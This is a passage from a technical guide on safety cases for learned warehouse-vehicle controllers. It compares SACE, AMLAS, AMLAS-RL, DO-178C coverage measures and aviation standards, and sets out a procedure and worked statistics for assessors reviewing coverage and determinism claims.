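For the warehouse, the side claim would be that the circumstances at any moment are either on the list or recognisably not on it. Writing this claim down reveals a gap, because if someone carries a ladder across the aisle above the height of the laser scanner, the vehicle's readings look like those for an empty aisle. Claims 1 to 4 don't cover ladders, and claim 5 helps only if a sensor detects one. The engineers have to fit a higher sensor, or keep ladders out while vehicles are running and record that rule as an assumption.

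The SACE guidance by Hawkins and colleagues gives a systematic way to look for such holes. For each decision, analysts compare the actual situation with the machine's internal representation of it. The example in the guidance is a robot that may meet an object on its planned path.

| Object there? | Robot believes it is there? | Continue | Slow down | Change path | Stop and wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
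| Yes | Yes | Collision | Less severe collision | Safe | May obstruct others |
| Yes | No | Collision | Less severe collision | Not possible | May obstruct others |
| No | No | Safe | – | – | – |

A robot that changes path whenever it believes there is an object, and otherwise continues, has exactly one action for each belief. It still hits the object in the second row because it does not believe the object is there. Coverage and determinism over beliefs are therefore not enough. The warehouse engineers have to sort recordings into the sixteen situations by what a person saw in the aisle, not by what the vehicle's detector reported.

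The example table leaves out the case where the robot perceives an object that isn't there. Hawkins and colleagues discuss this case using a car that stops at a roundabout for a nonexistent cyclist and so may be hit from behind.

### Recording and weighing doubts

Bloomfield and colleagues write doubts into the argument and call them *defeaters*. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe a claim is false, such as a log in which the vehicle only slowed for a person. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to distrust the support for a claim. If all 300 readings of "person ahead" came from one sunny afternoon, claim 3 may still be true, but the readings no longer show it. The engineers answer a defeater by adding evidence, changing the vehicle or narrowing the claim, and the argument grows as they do.

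Doubts also add up, so if the engineers were 95% sure of each of the six claims, and the doubts were independent, they would be only about 74% sure that all six hold (0.95⁶). To be 95% sure of all six without assuming independence, they would need to be a little over 99% sure of each. But nobody can measure a figure like "95% sure that the list is adequate". Bloomfield and colleagues call calculating confidence a research topic, and expect that in many cases people will instead judge whether each doubt still matters.

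### How published arguments divide the problem

Bragg and Habli's safe reconfiguration argument, introduced in the previous section, has a claim for each of four modes: a safe configuration, a safe change to another configuration, a safe move to a fail-safe state, and the fail-safe state itself. These are modes of the controller, whereas the warehouse argument covers the situations around the vehicle.

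If the weights are frozen, the vehicle changes configuration only when someone installs a new version. The assurance argument then depends almost entirely on the claim that the current configuration is safe. Bragg and Habli do not develop this claim, but they expect verification results to support it, including checks made while the system runs.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) follows the development of a learned component instead. Paterson and colleagues divide the work into six stages:

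1. set the scope of the safety claim
2. translate the system's safety requirements into requirements for the learned model
3. manage the data
4. train the model
5. verify it
6. deploy it

Each stage ends with an *argument pattern*, a template with blanks in curly brackets. In the first pattern, the claim is that {the component} satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in the defined environment. The developers fill in the component's name and attach descriptions of the component, the system and the environment. The pattern also records an assumption that the wider safety process has found the right requirements. If that process missed a hazard, the developers can fill in every later blank correctly and still have an unsafe machine.

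In one case that Paterson and colleagues mention, deploying a system for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed a hazard that its designers had not identified. The system could make a correct diagnosis but give an incomplete map of the affected tissue, so the team had to go back to the hazard analysis.

AMLAS-RL keeps the six stages of AMLAS. Imrie and colleagues mainly change the third, replacing the data sets with training, test and verification plans. They also make the controller's requirements in the second stage overlap with those of the whole system, because a controller that drives the vehicle largely determines what the vehicle does.

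Imrie and colleagues also describe a 2024 safety case for a learned component on the Quanser QCar, a small self-driving car for teaching and research. It applies three AMLAS stages to an existing component and concentrates on hazard analysis, safety requirements and deployment. Those topics match the first, second and sixth stages, so the skipped stages were probably data, training and verification, where an assessor would look for evidence of training coverage and test coverage. The lead author's thesis, *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024), starts from the complaint that gaps in the literature hold back thorough assurance.

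The SACE guidance covers the whole machine. Its top claim is divided into safety inside the defined operating context and safety outside it. Hawkins and colleagues revised the guidance in July 2026, mainly changing the verification stage.

### Where coverage and determinism enter

| Argument | Where coverage enters | Where determinism enters | What remains undeveloped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe reconfiguration | Four modes of the system | As a property that a learning system lacks | Evidence for all four modes |
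| AMLAS | Completeness of the data; choice of verification data | Checks after moving to new hardware or software | Methods for reinforcement learning |
| AMLAS-RL | The simulator's range; exploration during training | No separate claim | Deployment; a finished argument |
| Quanser case | Hazard analysis and requirements | Possibly in deployment checks | Probably data, training and verification |
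| SACE | The operating domain, its scenarios, and the test cases | No separate claim in the testing argument | Safety after release; the learned component itself |

In the AMLAS example of a road-sign detector, the data should include every viable combination of six features. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, and background light, obscured signs and damaged signs have three each, so there are up to 1,728 combinations. Paterson and colleagues accept that verification is unlikely to achieve complete coverage for most real systems. They suggest adding formal proofs, but say the methods do not yet scale to many networks that industry uses.

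SACE nominally sets a higher standard, because its argument pattern includes the claim that the developers have identified the relevant operating scenarios "completely and correctly". But Hawkins and colleagues also write that nobody can specify an open environment such as a city street exhaustively and in detail, and that the aim is to keep the unidentified part as small as possible. A developer who copies the claim word for word is therefore promising something that the guidance treats as impossible. A claim that the scenarios were "identified by the following methods, with the following known gaps" would be easier to defend.

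The list's level of detail matters as much as its length. Hawkins and colleagues point out that an entry for "door" can hide an important difference, because a laser scanner may not detect a translucent door. An entry for "people" can likewise hide the difference between adults and children.

Determinism gets much less attention. To support a claim by testing under SACE, developers show that the test cases passed, that there were enough of them, and that the testing was trustworthy. A controller that samples its actions could satisfy all three by passing each case once. The assessor should therefore add a claim that a passed test would pass again.

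AMLAS comes closest in its last stage. Suppose developers train a model with one software library and install it with a lighter one that stores the weights less precisely. Paterson and colleagues have them rerun the verification on the installed hardware. This can show that the model still meets its limits, but the two versions may get similar scores even if their outputs differ on many individual inputs.

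These methods leave the same gap at each level for a learned controller. SACE leaves the learned component to AMLAS, which focuses on supervised learning. AMLAS-RL is meant to fill that gap, but its example vehicle failed verification when it started near an obstacle, so the team never reached deployment. Imrie and colleagues publish the plans and the results, but not the completed arguments.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety cases depend on the same inputs producing the same outputs, and that AI breaks this pattern. Their main concern is generative AI, where a supplier can change a model without the owner's knowledge, but a warehouse could have this problem with a deterministic controller too. If the supplier updates the vehicles overnight, claim 6 is false in the morning, and the evidence for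 the old version no longer supports claims 3 and 4.

### Why structural coverage says little about a network

Aviation has the best-known rules on test coverage. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software in certified aircraft, developers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the program those tests exercised. This is *structural coverage*, and how much of it they need depends on how bad a failure could be:

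- *Statement coverage* means that the tests have run every statement.
- *Decision coverage* adds that every decision in the code has come out both true and false.
- *Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), for the most critical software, adds that each condition inside a decision has changed the outcome on its own.

For example, the repaired warehouse rule for "slow" applies when there is no obstacle and no person, and there is a door or another vehicle. Two tests are enough for decision coverage of this rule, but MC/DC requires five.

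| Situation | Factors present | Slow? | What the test shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| s9 | door | yes | starting point |
| s1 | none | no | removing the door changes the result |
| s2 | other vehicle | yes | adding a vehicle to s1 changes the result |
| s13 | door and obstacle | no | adding an obstacle to s9 changes the result |
| s11 | door and person | no | adding a person to s9 changes the result |

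If a programmer had forgotten the condition about people, the vehicle would slow in s11 instead of stopping, and the last test would fail. The measure works because each condition in the code corresponds to something in the requirement.

A network's code has no condition that checks for people. Almost any reading runs the same code, as the section on listing situations explained, so a few readings are enough for full MC/DC, even if the weights are random. Full MC/DC shows that the testers have exercised the arithmetic, but it is no evidence that the vehicle stops for people.

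SCSC (2022), a set of assurance objectives from the Safety Critical Systems Club, a professional network, discusses some replacements. Testers can count how many of a network's neurons, or combinations of neurons, the tests have activated. This can be informative, but it is not equivalent to MC/DC, and hardware built for fast networks may not give testers access to the neurons. Testers can also count combinations of conditions outside the machine, as in the section on listing situations. SCSC (2022) also suggests testing the opposite of a requirement, which for a pedestrian detector means using images that definitely contain no pedestrian. In a warehouse, testers might hang a coat on a rack.

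For reinforcement learning, the SCSC objectives relate coverage to the number of state-action pairs attempted. That measure suits training better than testing. With sixteen states and four actions there are 64 pairs, but a frozen deterministic policy takes only one action per state, so its test coverage can't exceed 16 pairs, or 25%. Testers could force the other 48 pairs to learn what those actions lead to, but they would no longer be testing the installed policy.

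### What approval bodies ask in late 2026

Aviation still has no finished standard for developing learned components. SAE International and EUROCAE, which both write aviation standards, set up a joint committee in 2019. Its first publication was SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a statement of concerns that also set out what a new standard would need. The committee then drafted that standard, known as both ED-324 and ARP6983.

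EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft from 1 August until mid-September 2025. That August, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish ED-324 in June 2026, but they missed that date. EUROCAE still lists it as a draft, and the committee's next meeting is on 7 December 2026.

The committee's description of its task refers to the "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" of AI. This is misleading for a controller with frozen weights that always takes the highest-scoring action, because its actions are harder to predict than to repeat. An applicant who answers the committee's concern with a replay log has shown that the actions can be repeated, but not that they can be predicted.

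The second issue of EASA's concept paper, already in use, gives guidance for Level 1 and Level 2 applications, in which AI assists people or works together with them. It does not cover machines that act with no human oversight. Applicants define the operating domain, show that their data are complete and representative of it (training coverage), and show that the trained model is stable under small changes in its input (robustness). Action coverage and determinism alone would not satisfy either of these. Only the proposed third issue covers reinforcement learning.

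In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification on safety and AI in road vehicles. This kind of document is a step below a full international standard. Manufacturers who follow it build an assurance argument and treat gaps in their data as a possible cause of unsafe behaviour. Paterson and colleagues list a draft of it among the documents AMLAS supported, which helps explain why it resembles AMLAS.

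None of these documents sets a coverage percentage for a warehouse to reach, so the engineers have to choose and defend their own list, test counts and limits.

### A procedure for the assessor

An assessor may receive a claim such as "The controller has complete coverage because we trained it in simulation until it converged." Every part of this claim may be true in some sense. The following steps examine it part by part.

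1. *Find out what the words count.* "Coverage" could mean action coverage, test coverage or training coverage. The assessor asks which one, and over which list.
2. *State what the evidence shows by itself.* "Converged" usually means that the reward stopped rising. The training team could see that without knowing which situations the vehicle had met.
3. *Write down the missing step.* To get from convergence to coverage, one has to believe that the simulator can produce every listed situation, that training met each one often enough, and that a flat reward curve means the vehicle learned the right action in each.
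4. *Look for a controller that fits the evidence but not the claim.* If the simulator never puts an obstacle in a doorway, the reward can level off while the vehicle has no experience of blocked doorways. One such example is enough to reject the argument, even if the claim happens to be true.
5. *Match the evidence to the installed machine.* The assessor compares the hash, processor, software, sensors and building with those in the reports.
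6. *Repeat some of the work.* The assessor picks a few test cases, including rare ones that the report does not mention, and watches the team run them.
7. *Decide what would happen if the claim were false.* A mistake that the shield would catch calls for less evidence than one that ends in a collision with a person.

The fourth step is usually the quickest way to find a serious flaw. The full-speed vehicle from the first section is a useful test, because any evidence that also fits that vehicle cannot show that a controller is safe.

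| Weak wording | Problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "The controller" | Could be any version | Give the version and its hash |
| "has complete coverage" | Does not say of what | Name the list, and separate actions, training and tests |
| "we trained it in simulation" | Describes an earlier policy in a model of the building | Count encounters in training, then test the frozen version |
| "until it converged" | Shows only that the reward levelled off | Leave it out, or report it as a record of training |

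The repaired claim could read:

> Version 3.2 outputs one of four actions for every reading. During training, it met each of the sixteen listed situations in at least 500 separate encounters. Testers then ran the frozen version in the simulator from 574 random starts in each situation, and it broke no safety requirement. With 95% confidence, its failure rate in the simulator is below 1% in all sixteen situations. The list leaves out lighting, floor condition and load, which claim 5 covers.

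The number 574 comes from testing sixteen situations at once. For a single situation, about 300 runs without a failure would be enough for 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. But any of the sixteen tests could give a wrong result, so the overall confidence could be much lower. If the testers allow each situation only a sixteenth of the 5% risk, each needs 574 failure-free runs, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05/16. That makes 9,184 runs in all, which is feasible in simulation.

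The repaired claim is longer and more modest, and it still doesn't show that the vehicle is safe. Without a shield, a failure rate of just under 1% would be far too high near people, and every run took place in the simulator. But a reviewer can now check each sentence and knows which other claims must support the rest of the safety argument.

### How well reviewers find flaws

Reviewers have good reason not to rely on one careful reading. As an earlier section described, two expert teams reviewed the requirements for the A-7 aircraft and missed 17 gaps that a program later found. Those teams were reviewing tables, and a reader knows what a complete table should look like. A missing claim in an argument is probably harder to notice, because an argument has no fixed number of claims.

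Published assurance work also contains small errors. The AMLAS-RL paper swaps two labels, as described earlier. In the 2026 SACE guidance, the explanation of one diagram refers back to a strategy, S2, that belongs to a different diagram. Neither error would mislead an expert for long, but people who knew the subject well missed both.

In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, an independent adviser and the Ministry of Defence had all been involved in its safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 concluded that a general assumption of safety had undermined the work, which was so poor that it missed the dangers it should have found.

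That assumption is a reason to give reviewers a different task. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend building a *counter case*, an argument that the claim is false, and they held two workshops where outside experts looked for defeaters in their templates. A reviewer asked to show that the warehouse vehicle will hit someone is more likely to think of the ladder than one asked to confirm that the paperwork is complete.

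The assessor can also estimate how many flaws remain by having two people review the argument separately. Suppose one finds eight flaws, the other finds six, and four are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's flaws, which suggests that the second reviewer finds about half of all the flaws. Six would then be about half of the total, so there are about twelve flaws. The two reviewers have found ten of them, so about two remain.

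The estimate is too low if both people overlook the same kinds of flaw, as two control engineers might. It's better to pair someone who understands neural networks with someone who has worked night shifts in the building.
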